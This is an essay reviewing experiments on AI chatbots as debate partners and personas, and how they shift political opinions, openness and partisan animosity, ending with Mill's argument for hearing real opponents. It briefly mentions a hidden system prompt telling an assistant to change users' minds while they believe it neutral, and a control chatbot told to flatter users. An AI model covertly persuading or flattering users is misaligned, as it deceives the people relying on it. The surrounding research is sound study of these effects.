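*Plurals* (2024) describes software for people who can write a little code. The user creates several AI agents, sometimes with personas drawn from the American National Election Studies, and chooses which agents see one another's answers. A moderator can then summarise the answers. This gives the user some control over drift towards agreement, because agents that never read each other's answers can't persuade one another. The user can also run different agents on different models.

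*Perspectra* (2025) presents a tool for developing research ideas, in which simulated experts from different disciplines talk in a threaded forum. The user can pick an expert and tell it to agree, disagree or ask a question. This is a simple way to revive a disagreement that has faded, but the user has to notice the change and want the disagreement back.

In *Argumentative Experience* (2024), Shi, Liu and colleagues tested a system in which AI personas debate a question. Participants gave their opinions on eight controversial topics, then used both this system and an ordinary search system while a device tracked their eye movements. With the debate system, they engaged more with material that challenged their beliefs, looked for a wider range of information, and became less convinced of their original views. Shi and colleagues attribute these effects to the format, which participants found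 livelier and easier to follow than search results. They also describe an earlier system by Zhang and colleagues, with personas that differed in age, gender, occupation and education. Its users also explored a range of perspectives, partly out of their own interest and partly because the system led them to, but that study had no comparison group.

Shi and colleagues' results suggest that a staged debate can get people to look at opposing arguments, even though one model may be writing every part. But people can become less convinced without becoming better informed, and a debate differs from a list of search results in many ways besides the disagreement. To find out what the simulated speakers add, researchers would have to compare the debate with a plain page of the same arguments.

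## Do people take disagreement differently when an AI voices it?

When the neighbour tells the voter that a rent cap will ruin small landlords, she knows he is a small landlord himself. An assistant making the same argument owns no apartments and has no vote, so she may consider the argument more fairly. She may also feel that a machine should not tell people how to vote. Researchers have found evidence of both reactions.

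Researchers have used two kinds of experiment. In one, they show everyone the same words but tell some participants that a person wrote them and others that an AI did. Any difference in response then comes from what people think of the source. In the other, participants talk with either a person or a model. This is closer to the choice a voter would face between talking to a person and talking to an AI, but people and models also make different arguments in different ways, so researchers can't tell how much of any difference comes from knowing who is speaking.

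### The same words under two labels

Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), in *Receptive to AI*, found that people were more open to disagreement when they thought it came from an AI. In four preregistered experiments, about 2,100 participants each read a message that opposed their beliefs. According to Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion*, the researchers prepared the messages themselves and attributed them to either an AI or a human.

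The first two experiments used a message about universal healthcare. One compared ChatGPT with another participant, and the other compared it with an expert on the subject.

| Average rating of the source | ChatGPT (first experiment) | Another participant | ChatGPT (second experiment) | An expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 4.14 | 4.64 | 4.21 | 5.06 |
| Informative | 6.16 | 5.30 | 6.35 | 5.82 |
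| Intent on persuading | 5.17 | 5.59 | 5.26 | 6.54 |

Participants thought ChatGPT was more informative than the expert, although both groups had read the same text. They still attributed some persuasive intent to ChatGPT, scoring it only 0.42 lower on this measure than another participant.

The third experiment used a message about vaccination that participants believed came from either Google's chatbot Bard or a social media influencer. Those in the Bard group were more receptive to the opposing position, more willing to share the message and more inclined to look for further information. The fourth experiment used a message about gun control, attributed to either Google's model PaLM 2 or an advocacy group. Participants were again more receptive and more willing to share the message when they believed it came from the AI.

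The differences in receptiveness and sharing were statistically significant (p < 0.001), so they were unlikely to be due to chance, but they were not necessarily large. Participants in the AI group showed less animosity than those in the advocacy group condition. They rated the other side at 40.5 rather than 36.0 on a feeling thermometer, where higher numbers mean warmer feelings, and credited it with slightly more positive traits (4.81 against 4.45). Lu and colleagues describe their evidence that the AI label changes attitudes as preliminary.

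The choice of human sources probably made the AI look better by comparison. Advocacy groups exist to persuade, and few people would go to an influencer for advice on vaccines. The results of the last two experiments may therefore reflect distrust of those sources more than trust in AI. The neighbour also has an interest in the outcome, but the voter has known him for years, and none of the four experiments included anyone like him.

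Experiments that measured whether people changed their minds have found less benefit from the AI label. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about four policies, including paying college athletes and importing drugs. They attributed the messages to an expert AI model, to a human policy expert or to nobody. On average, the messages moved opinions by 9.7 points out of 100. The AI label produced about 1 point less change than the human label, a difference that could easily be chance. The labels also didn't affect how accurate people thought the message was or whether they meant to share it. However, the researchers deliberately chose policies that few people feel strongly about, so an AI label had little hostility to reduce.

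Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested beliefs that people held more firmly. Their 955 participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief that most experts reject, and GPT-4o then argued against it for two rounds. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor making the model sound more human made a significant difference.

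The word "expert" was ambiguous. When participants in that group later described the conversation, 45 percent clearly referred to a human, 21 percent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. But in an interview reported by Dolan (2025) in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, Boissin cautioned that the source may matter in other settings.

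In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found that an AI was less persuasive about Covid-19 when it was labelled as an AI, the opposite of what they had predicted. Claude Sonnet 4 argued for three rounds with people who believed a conspiracy theory about the pandemic. Some knew they were talking to an AI. Others thought their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training, and the researchers added delays and spelling mistakes to make this believable. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a human.

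Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, which contradicts Lu and colleagues' results. But they gave these ratings after the debate, so some may have called the AI biased because it had just argued against them. The researchers also removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and those who remained may have been easier to persuade. In both groups, Claude's replies were rewritten to sound more human and less polite, which people who knew they were talking to an AI may have found strange.

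### When people compare or guess the authors

In most label experiments, each participant sees one message and one label. People may react differently when they have to choose between a human argument and an AI argument. Palmer and Spirling (2024), in *Large language models can argue in convincing ways about politics*, had crowdworkers and a model write arguments about American politics, then asked judges which were stronger. The model's arguments did at least as well as the human ones when the judges didn't know who had written them, but judges who did know preferred the human arguments.

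Research on health messages shows a similar pattern. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a study by Karinshak and colleagues in which people rated AI-written pro-vaccination messages above those from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Once they knew the sources, they preferred the agency's messages.

These preferences contradict Lu and colleagues less directly than they seem to, because judging which of two arguments is stronger is different from being willing to hear an argument against one's own view. The voter might prefer her neighbour's argument when comparing it with an assistant's and still find it easier to take criticism from the assistant.

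The evidence on moral questions is less favourable to AI. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) showed people justifications for moral and non-moral choices, some written by humans and some by language models. Participants reported whether they agreed with each justification and guessed whether a human or an AI had written it. They guessed correctly more often than chance, but less than 75 percent of the time. Overall, they did not prefer the human justifications, and in particularly difficult moral cases they preferred the AI ones. But they were less likely to agree with a justification if they believed an AI had written it, even when a human had.

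This is a less clean test than assigning labels at random, because a participant may have guessed "AI" because they disliked the justification. Cost-benefit language can prompt both the dislike and the guess. People tended to disagree with justifications that weighed up lives saved, and Garcia and colleagues suggest that they may have expected an AI to reason that way. Some readers in the PARETO survey also objected to cost-benefit reasoning about moral questions. If the neighbour argues that the cap would reduce the total number of apartments, the voter may treat this as one of his reasons, but the same argument from an assistant may confirm her suspicion that a machine considers only numbers.

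### Talking with a person or a machine

Labels can't capture the differences between what people and models write. Stanford University describes experiments in which Robb Willer and his colleagues had participants read political messages without knowing who had written them. Human and AI messages were about equally persuasive, but participants credited the human messages with good stories and personal experience, and the AI messages with logic and clear facts. An assistant would have to invent a personal detail like the neighbour's unrepaired roof.

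Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, compared conversations with a human and with GPT-4o. He asked Americans, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether the United States should admit fewer immigrants each year, and excluded anyone who chose the middle answer. Some then discussed the question with the model, and others with a participant from the opposite side of the scale, who could earn a $1 bonus for persuading them. A third group just read a list of arguments. The model and the human persuaders had the same list, though the humans did not have to use it.

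Walter measured how far each person's opinion was from the middle, so the distance could range from 0 to 3.

| What participants did | Participants | Average change in distance from the middle | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to GPT-4o | 287 | −0.14 | Yes |
| Talked to a person | 283 | −0.10 | No |
| Read the list of arguments | 277 | −0.24 | Yes |

The paper's abstract describes all three treatments as successful, but the change after talking to a person could have been due to chance. The list of arguments did best in this table, though the differences between treatments were not significant in the main comparison. After further adjustment for participants' original opinions and other characteristics, both kinds of conversation did slightly worse than the list. So this experiment gives no reason to think that a conversation, with a person or an AI, changes minds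 better than a written list of arguments.

The conversations differed more in how people experienced them. Participants enjoyed talking to the model most and reading the list least. They felt the model addressed their concerns better than a person did. This may be partly because the AI conversations included more arguments, with a median of five compared with three in the human conversations. Some human conversations contained no arguments.

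After talking to the model, people agreed slightly more that their opponents shared their moral values, by 2.9 points out of 100. Talking to a person produced no significant change. People who had talked to a real opponent or read the list said they understood the other side less well than before, while those who had talked to the model showed no significant change. The friendlier conversation with the model did not make people more generous. When participants could give part of a dollar to someone with the opposite opinion, all three groups gave about 20 to 25 cents.

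Walter told the human persuaders to move their partners towards the middle and to keep this goal secret, so they were not quite arguing for what they believed. Someone who wanted much less immigration, for example, had to persuade a supporter of immigration to take a moderate position rather than change sides. A neighbour who wants the voter to reject the cap has a different task and might argue with more conviction.

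In a much smaller study, *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) collected 38 debates between people and models, using GPT-4 Turbo and a version of ChatGPT from the same period. People were more critical of the arguments when they knew or suspected that an AI was involved. That isn't necessarily a fault in someone testing her own view, but it suggests that people won't always judge an enjoyable partner's arguments less critically.

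### Is apparent impartiality the reason?

Lu and colleagues argue that people are more open to AI because it seems less biased, better informed and less intent on persuading them. Their statistical analysis of the vaccination experiment supports this explanation, but they did not vary these impressions to see whether openness changed.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) did something closer to that in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* by attacking ChatGPT's reputation for neutrality before people talked to it. Each of their 2,144 American participants held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject. One of these beliefs was that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing, so the voter might have qualified for the study. ChatGPT, running on GPT-4.1, then tried over three rounds to persuade the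 participant of the economists' view.

Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens:

- The first was blank.
- The second warned that AI systems may be biased despite their developers' efforts, without saying in which direction.
- The third warned that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party the participant opposed.
- The fourth added information linking Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to that party.

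DiGiuseppe and Robison told participants only true things about Altman. Participants closer to the Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Those closer to the Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. A photograph showed him with Nancy Pelosi or with Trump.

With no warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.93 after the third screen and 0.86 after the fourth. The fourth screen, the strongest warning, reduced persuasion by 28 percent, with an uncertainty range of 16 to 40 percent. Among people who had agreed strongly with the belief, the share who completely reversed their view dropped from 34 to 22 percent.

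The general warning on the second screen made almost no difference. People seem to care less about whether a model is biased than about whether it is biased against them. Participants who had seen the strongest warning also wrote more and argued back more instead of simply dismissing the model, so some suspicion might help a user who wants to practise defending her view. But these participants were less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again.

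The experiment shows that a model can lose some of its influence by appearing partisan and still keep most of it. It doesn't show that apparent impartiality accounts for 28 percent of the persuasion, because some participants already thought ChatGPT biased and others may not have believed the warning. It also had no human persuader for comparison, so it can't show whether AI depends more on seeming neutral than people do. A similar warning about an economist's political donations might have reduced his influence just as much.

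### Why the findings conflict

The results may be mixed because the AI was compared with different kinds of people. It did well against an influencer and an advocacy group, and badly against a student, a journalist and a trainee social worker, who had no obvious stake in Covid-19 conspiracy theories. Ballot and colleagues suggest that these characters may have seemed unusually neutral. An AI label may help most when the alternative is a person with an obvious interest, as it is for the voter. This can't fully explain the results, though, because Lu and colleagues' participants thought ChatGPT was less biased than an expert.

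Attitudes to AI may also have changed. Bard and PaLM 2 date from 2023, when many people had little experience of chatbots. Ballot and colleagues suggest that disappointing encounters, bad press and fears of manipulation have since made people more wary, and that people may be especially cautious about AI on health. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes research by Ji and Zhang that fits this idea. An "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly made up for it. But Lu and colleagues found a benefit on vaccination, so health alone doesn't explain the difference. Repeating their experiments with a current assistant would be a better test.

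The studies also measure different things, since people can be willing to hear an argument without being persuaded by it. Participants in an experiment have to read the message, while in daily life people can avoid arguments they don't want to hear. If the AI label mainly gets people to start reading, an experiment that shows everyone the same message would miss most of that benefit.

How someone disagrees may matter more than who they are. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, a study of 3,231 people in Britain and the United States, found that respondents became more open to other views when a counterargument used evidence and a respectful tone. It made no significant difference whether the counterargument came from a supporter of their own party or another party. A polite, well-informed assistant could therefore have an advantage even if people feel no special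 trust in machines.

People's reactions may also depend on who starts the conversation. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name a political issue that mattered to them. Each person then read about a campaign on the other side that wanted to contact people like them. The campaign would use either a human campaigner or a chatbot, and would aim either to inform or to persuade.

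People found the chatbot less acceptable than the human, by 0.58 points on a seven-point scale in the United States and 0.55 in Britain. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it, expected less benefit from the contact, felt a greater threat to their freedom to decide, and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. An openly persuasive purpose raised this sense of threat by 0.87 points in the United States and 0.79 in Britain, much more than using a chatbot did (0.19 and 0.27).

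Yet people were no less willing to take part when the contact came from a chatbot. In Britain, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to the chatbot than those who don't. This suggests that an assistant could reach some people who would never discuss the rent cap with a neighbour. The study can't confirm this, because participants judged a description and never talked to a campaigner or a chatbot.

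It seems reasonable that people would resent an opposing campaign's chatbot that contacts them uninvited, but welcome an assistant that has no evident loyalty to either side and disagrees because they asked it to, even if both used the same model and made the same arguments. But this remains a guess, since Jungherr and Rauchfleisch did not vary who started the contact, and every message in their study came from an opposing campaign. A test would need to give people the same chatbot and vary whether they choose to open it or receive a message from it, and whether a campaign or a neutral organisation is behind it.

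### Whether the openness is deserved

If the voter listens more readily to an assistant because she wrongly thinks it is impartial, she may still be better off. People tend to judge evidence against their own side too harshly, as the participants in the death penalty experiment did. An AI label could reduce some of that harshness and help her judge the case against the cap more fairly, even though it does so by giving her a false belief about the source.

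This works best for arguments she can examine herself, such as the claim that a cap discourages tenants from moving. The merit of that argument doesn't depend on who makes it. But if the assistant tells her that construction fell by a third in another city after a similar law, she probably can't judge whether the figure is right, whether the law caused the fall, or whether the assistant has left out a city where construction rose. She has to rely on the assistant, and a false impression that it is impartial can mislead her.

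Lu and colleagues' experiments don't distinguish helpful openness from gullibility. According to Stanford University, participants who supported vaccination read a case against it, and the AI label could make them more receptive whether or not the case was sound. Tormala acknowledges that "our research is agnostic to whether or not the information is accurate."

The belief that an AI isn't trying to persuade anyone was also false in several of these experiments. Walter, Ballot and colleagues, and DiGiuseppe and Robison all instructed a model to change people's minds. A company or campaign could put the same instruction in a hidden system prompt.

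People's sense of a model's neutrality is also easy to change. When DiGiuseppe and Robison told Republicans that a model leaned left and told Democrats that the same model leaned right, both groups became more likely to see it as biased against them. Even when told nothing about its leaning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to see it as biased against them. They may have had some reason to, since liberals liked GPT 5.4's default answers more than conservatives did in the PARETO study.

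The voter relies less on the assistant's impartiality if she asks it for the best case against the cap than if she asks it which way to vote. She knows the case will be one-sided, like a lawyer's brief, and can concentrate on the arguments, though she still has to trust that the assistant hasn't left out the best one.

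## Does arguing with an AI change how people see an issue and their opponents?

The voter could spend the same quarter of an hour writing alone about the rent cap instead of arguing about it with an assistant. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) compared these two activities among 527 American Democrats and Republicans. 469 participants argued with GPT-5.1 and only 58 wrote an essay, on issues including voting by mail and drilling for oil and gas.

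People in the AI group imagined they were at a party where an outspoken acquaintance had just announced an opinion, and their task was to take the other side. The researchers varied three things at random:

- **The side.** Some participants argued for their own view. Others played devil's advocate against it, while the AI defended what they really believed.
- **The style.** The AI either debated to win ("No offense, but...") or discussed the issue and looked for common ground ("Help me see what I'm missing...").
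- **The bonus.** Some participants could earn £1 for changing the AI's mind or showing it its blind spots.

The essay writers also argued either for or against their own view, but nobody replied to them.

Psychologists often report the size of an effect as d:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individuals' scores differ. Researchers usually consider a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.43 means the average person in one group scored higher than about two thirds of the other group.

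| Outcome, AI compared with essay | Arguing for one's own view | Arguing against one's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion moved towards the other side | More with the AI (d = 0.43) | No clear difference |
| Gap between views of the two sides narrowed | Slightly more with the AI (d = 0.33, not quite significant) | No clear difference |
| Empathy with the other side during the task | Higher with the AI (d = 0.74) | Lower with the AI (d = 0.53) |

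"Empathy" here means how well people felt they understood the other side's perspective at the time.

The AI seems to have helped when it gave participants arguments they didn't already accept. When participants argued against their own view, the AI defended that view, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that hearing an eloquent chatbot do this discouraged them from reconsidering it. So the voter would do better to defend the cap and let the assistant oppose it. If she wants to practise making the landlord's case, she may be better off doing so alone, or at least asking the assistant for a discussion rather than a debate. Among people arguing against their own view, the friendlier discussion narrowed the gap between their views of the two sides more than the debate did (d = 0.26).

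This advice rests on very few essay writers. If the 58 were split evenly, about 29 argued each side, and the p-value for the 0.43 implies a plausible range of roughly 0.1 to 0.8. Change of opinion was also an exploratory outcome. The main outcome was the gap between people's views of the two sides. The researchers predicted that the AI would narrow this gap more than the essay would, but it did not when they pooled all the conditions. They also expected devil's advocates to benefit most, as students do in classroom debates, but found the reverse.

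The essay writers had no partner, so the comparison can't separate the effect of arguing with an AI from the effect of arguing with anyone. Also, 17 percent of those assigned to argue against their own view with the AI never did. People who argued for their own view with the AI ended up supporting democratic norms less than those who wrote essays for their own view (d = 0.35). But 44 percent of participants had started with the highest possible score on this measure, so their scores could only stay the same or fall.

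Playing devil's advocate may have had a delayed benefit. Two weeks later, participants who had argued against their own view with the AI now described themselves as slightly more inclined to take other people's perspectives. Zhu and colleagues think arguments people come up with themselves may take longer to influence them. This finding was also exploratory, though. A third of the participants didn't return, and the essay group used for comparison had shrunk to ten people.

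### What a friendlier opponent changes

In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel studied the opponent's manner more closely. Their two experiments, with 1,035 Americans in total, covered gun regulation, energy policy, the federal deficit and the war in Ukraine. Each participant explained their most extreme opinion on these issues, then exchanged at least six messages with a GPT-4o-mini chatbot, knowing it was an AI.

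One chatbot argued bluntly. Another argued with conversational receptiveness, hedging its claims and acknowledging what the participant had said. A third added active listening, mostly by ending its messages with questions about the participant's view. The control chatbot had a pleasant conversation about firefighters. The second experiment left out the chatbot that was receptive but asked no questions.

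The listening chatbot's results, combined across both experiments, were:

| Outcome | Compared with the firefighter chat | Compared with the blunt chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Less extreme opinion on the issue | d = 0.27 | No clear difference |
| Better view of opponents' character | d = 0.31 | d = 0.31 |
| Warmer feelings towards opponents | d = 0.23 | d = 0.55 |

The blunt chatbot moderated people's opinions as much as the polite, listening one (d = 0.28 against the firefighter chat). The effect was modest, about a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 5, and in the first experiment alone the groups did not differ significantly.

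The chatbot's manner mattered much more for how people felt about their opponents. The two figures for warmth suggest that people felt colder toward their opponents after talking to the blunt chatbot than after a chat about firefighters. The opponents they rated were human, so an unpleasant chatbot seems to have made them think less kindly of people who had nothing to do with it.

The listening chatbot also raised intellectual humility (d = 0.26), which the researchers measured with statements about, for example, being open to new information that might change one's view. Participants wrote more receptively to this chatbot, but when they later replied to another person's opinion on a different topic, they were no more receptive than other participants. Receptiveness towards an assistant may therefore not carry over to conversations with people.

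### A more accurate picture of opponents

The voter could also interview a persona instead of arguing with it. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) gave 500 partisans ten minutes to find out what a typical member of the other party thought about environmental policy. GPT-4o played that person based only on a party label.

The average Republican mildly favoured buying green products, but before the conversation Democrats thought the average Republican opposed it. The persona also understated this support. Its answers averaged 3.08 on a scale from 1 to 5, while those of real Republicans averaged 3.73. But the Democrats' own guesses were further off, so talking to the persona still made them more accurate. Republicans improved less because they already had a fairly good idea of what Democrats thought.

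This result is more favorable to personas than the simulation studies suggested. If the voter imagines that opponents of the cap despise tenants, even a caricature of a landlord may be milder than the landlord she imagines. On another question, her guess might be more accurate than the persona, and she couldn't tell. The evidence on accuracy also has no control group, because the researchers only asked the same people before and after the conversation.

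The effect on warmth has better support. In a further experiment with 679 Democrats, those who had talked to a Republican persona rated their warmth toward Republicans at 29.2 out of 100, compared with 17.0 after a chat about cats and dogs and 17.1 after a game of Space Invaders.

How warmly people feel toward an opponent may depend on whether the opponent's position surprises them. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 Americans talk to GPT-4.1 about an issue of their choice. The chatbot spoke as a member of either party and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. The researchers compared the other combinations with the one in which the chatbot spoke as a member of the participant's own party and agreed with them.

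An opponent who agreed with people reduced their affective polarization by 5.3 points out of 100, mostly by making them warmer towards the other party. A member of their own party who disagreed with them reduced it by 3.1 points, mostly by making them colder towards their own party. Affective polarization can therefore fall because people like their own side less, even if their view of their opponents changes little.

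The remaining version of the chatbot, an opponent who disagrees, is the most like the voter's neighbour. It reduced affective polarization by 3.0 points, but the effect disappeared when the researchers counted only participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. Some of those who misidentified it may have mistaken the chatbot's politeness for agreement. None of the conversations made people's opinions on the issue more moderate or more extreme.

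### How long the effects last

Most of these measurements were taken within minutes of a conversation. When researchers checked later, most of the added warmth had gone. In another experiment by Lira Luttges and colleagues, with 1,104 Democrats, five minutes with a Republican persona raised warmth by nearly 10 points. A week later the difference was 1 point and no longer significant, although an analysis better suited to the very low ratings suggested that about a fifth of the effect remained. The only effect Kim and colleagues still found after at least four weeks was that participants who had met a disagreeing member of their own party thought that party was further from their position. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the gap between people's views of the two sides had widened again by the second session, though participants were then asked about a new issue.

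Changes of opinion may last longer. Before comparing AI and human persuaders, Walter ran an experiment in which 811 Americans discussed aid to Ukraine with GPT-4o for six minutes. By his measure, the conversations reduced polarization by about 20 percentage points compared with a control chatbot, and the effect was still significant a month later. He disguised the follow-up as an unrelated survey, so participants had little reason to give the answers they thought he wanted.

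However, the 20-point difference is hard to interpret because Walter instructed his control chatbot, which he calls neutral, to make participants feel validated and leave with more confidence in their opinion. Part of the difference may come from this flattery. If so, the result is as much evidence of the harm of an agreeable assistant as of the benefit of an opposing one.

### Moderate opinions and well-reasoned ones

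Walter treated the view that the United States should keep its current level of support for Ukraine as unpolarized, and he told the chatbot to steer people towards it. That view was the midpoint of his scale, but that doesn't make it right. Hruschka and Appel also measured distance from the midpoint, though they deliberately chose issues on which they thought some moderation would be good for democracy.

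An invented example shows what this kind of measure can miss. Two people rate the rent cap from −5 (strongly against) to +5 (strongly in favour), and one starts at +4 and the other at −4. Each argues with a chatbot that takes the opposite side, and each moves half a point towards the middle. Their average distance from the middle falls from 4 to 3.5, and the experimenter reports this as a success.

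If the evidence best supports a rating of −4, the supporter's error has fallen from 8 to 7.5 and the opponent's has risen from 0 to 0.5, so their average error is still 4. An AI that argues equally well against everyone pushes some people towards the truth and others away from it.

Moderation might still be an improvement on average if people with extreme opinions are usually overconfident. That is plausible, but testing it would require a question with a known answer. Researchers can check this for false conspiracy theories, where losing confidence makes people more accurate, but not for questions such as whether a city should cap rents.

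Some direct evidence suggests that people can become more moderate without arguing any better. Enríquez (2025), in *Beyond argumentation*, ran two experiments with 5,000 participants in which a chatbot asked people to spell out the arguments for their view. The chatbot introduced no outside information, according to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), which summarises the work. In the second experiment, people with extreme views on abortion, handguns and voter identification still became more moderate, and gave more money across party lines, than those whose chatbot only corrected their grammar. In the transcripts, moderation was associated with greater consideration of other perspectives, not with better arguments.

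In that experiment, nobody presented the opposing case to the participants. So a person becoming more moderate is poor evidence that she has met a strong opposing argument, let alone answered it. She may have noticed for the first time how little she had to say for her own side. That would be a gain in self-knowledge, but she might have learned the same thing by trying to write out her case alone.

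Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026) measured reasoning more directly in *Search or Chat?*. They asked 194 people to list arguments for and against a proposal, such as banning bottled water or requiring school uniforms. Participants then researched the proposal with either a search engine or a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini, listed arguments again and explained their position. The researchers counted new arguments and scored each explanation from 0 to 4, with up to two points for coherence and two for the perspectives it mentioned. Results with the chatbot and the search engine did not differ significantly on either measure.

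This chatbot answered questions and did not argue back, so the result doesn't show whether an opponent would improve people's reasoning. Yu and colleagues' method could help test this. A researcher could score the voter's case for the cap before and after she argues with the assistant, and check whether the second version answers the objection about construction or just sounds less certain.

Other studies measure things that are easy to mistake for better reasoning:

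- Huang (2026), in *AI as a debate coach*, found that students who prepared for debates with an AI became more confident in their debating skills at each of three measurements. They may also have become better debaters, but confidence doesn't show it.
- Kim and colleagues scored how civil and substantial people's replies to the chatbot were. The scores were highest when an opponent disagreed with them, because people responded more to what it had said and elaborated more on their own points. This is good evidence of effort, though someone can elaborate at length on a bad argument.
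- In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), an AI moderator raised the number of distinct arguments in group discussions by about 8 percent. Participants did not report that their discussions were more open to different viewpoints.

### Towards human opponents or away from them

Practice with an assistant would be more valuable if it prepared the voter to talk with her neighbour. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 students discuss whether economic growth helps to protect the environment, first with a chatbot and then with a person. The chatbot, which used GPT-3.5, always opposed the student, always agreed, or gave an argument on each side.

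After the conversation, 59 percent of the students who talked with an opposing chatbot changed their stated position, compared with 33 percent of those with an agreeing chatbot and 31 percent of those with a balanced one. Moving from "agree" to "not sure" counted as a change. The difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. The paper's summary table also reports a significant difference between the opposing and agreeing chatbots, but its detailed results report none. Those two groups had 27 students each, so the gap between them is seven people.

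Students trusted the opposing chatbot least, rating it 4.56 out of 7, compared with 5.17 for the agreeing one and 5.49 for the balanced one. The researchers had told it to disagree whatever the student said, so it could switch sides when the student did. Two students noticed the inconsistency and thought the chatbot was unreliable. Three found it pushy or rigid. A human opponent would have changed position only if persuaded, and would have said so.

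The students then discussed the same question with a person. Those who had practised with the agreeing chatbot expressed agreement in 49 percent of their exchanges, compared with 31 percent for those who had practised with the opposing one. Explicit disagreement was about equally rare in both groups. When students liked their human partner, those from the opposing group tended to praise the partner's reasoning, while those from the agreeing group tended to praise the partner's friendliness. If the voter wants her neighbour to test her view, paying attention to his reasoning sounds like the better preparation.

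However, the human partner was a research assistant with a script, who disagreed for about ten minutes and gradually worked towards consensus. A real neighbour might not agree in the end. Song and colleagues also measured the changes of position before this second conversation began, so those changes don't show that the chatbot made anyone more open to persuasion by a person.

Hruschka and Appel found that people were more willing to talk to a person who disagreed with them after chatting with the listening chatbot than after chatting with the blunt one (d = 0.29). They did not report the same comparison with the firefighter chat, so the listening chatbot may have encouraged people, or the blunt one may have put them off.

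Kim and colleagues' participants appeared 0.82 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to have more political discussions after talking to an opponent who disagreed with them. Most of that gap probably wasn't caused by the disagreement. The researchers say the question asked about the group the chatbot represented, so some people rated future talks with their own party and others rated talks with the opposing one. Among those who had talked to an opponent, disagreement lowered willingness by only about 0.2 points more than agreement did.

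The best evidence comes from an experiment by Lira Luttges and colleagues, because participants had to follow through on what they chose. In the experiment, 1,069 partisans spent five minutes with either an AI persona from the other party or a chatbot that debated cats and dogs. They then chose between a three-minute conversation with a real opponent and three minutes of reflecting on their own death. The persona raised the share who chose the conversation from 61 to 67 percent. The increase was significant among Republicans but not among Democrats.

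So a short conversation with an AI can lead a few more people to choose time with a human opponent over thinking about dying. At home, though, the voter would be choosing between her neighbour and another conversation with the assistant. In a separate experiment on immigration, the same researchers found that people would accept nearly ten minutes of thinking about death to avoid three minutes with a human opponent, but only about five to avoid an AI one. If she also finds the assistant easier to face, she may keep going back to it and never talk to her neighbour.

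## Does it matter that nobody in the conversation holds the opposing view?

If the voter keeps going back to the assistant and never talks to her neighbour, everything she hears against the rent cap will come from a program that objects because she asked it to. John Stuart Mill thought that people should hear opposing arguments from those who mean them. He made the case in *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, the second chapter of his book *On Liberty* (1859). The argument has roughly five premises:

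1. Outside mathematics, a disputed question has reasons on both sides, and the truth depends on how they balance.
2. Someone who doesn't know the other side's reasons, or can't answer them, has no ground for preferring her own opinion.
3. To answer those reasons properly, she has to meet them in their most persuasive form and feel their full force.
4. Her own teachers won't present them that way, because they restate the arguments in their own terms and attach refutations.
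5. People who believe the arguments will, because they defend them in earnest and try as hard as they can.

Mill concludes that she must "be able to hear them from persons who actually believe them".

Most of this concerns the quality of the arguments. A model that wrote an excellent case against the cap would give the voter the opposing reasons in a persuasive form. Mill's warning about teachers would apply to an assistant that softened the case or followed each point with a rebuttal, but the voter can tell it not to. Belief matters only at the last step, because it makes people try hard. That may well be true of people, but GPT-4 argued persuasively for right-leaning positions without holding them.

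Mill accepted substitutes for real opponents. Where an important truth has no opponents, he wanted people to imagine some and give them the best arguments that "the most skilful devil's advocate can conjure up". He also wanted teachers to find a way to make objections feel as pressing as if a committed opponent were trying to convert the student. An assistant could be one way to do this. However, Mill meant these as remedies for a shortage of opponents, and the voter has an opponent next door. He thought it absurd to pass up real opponents who offer themselves.

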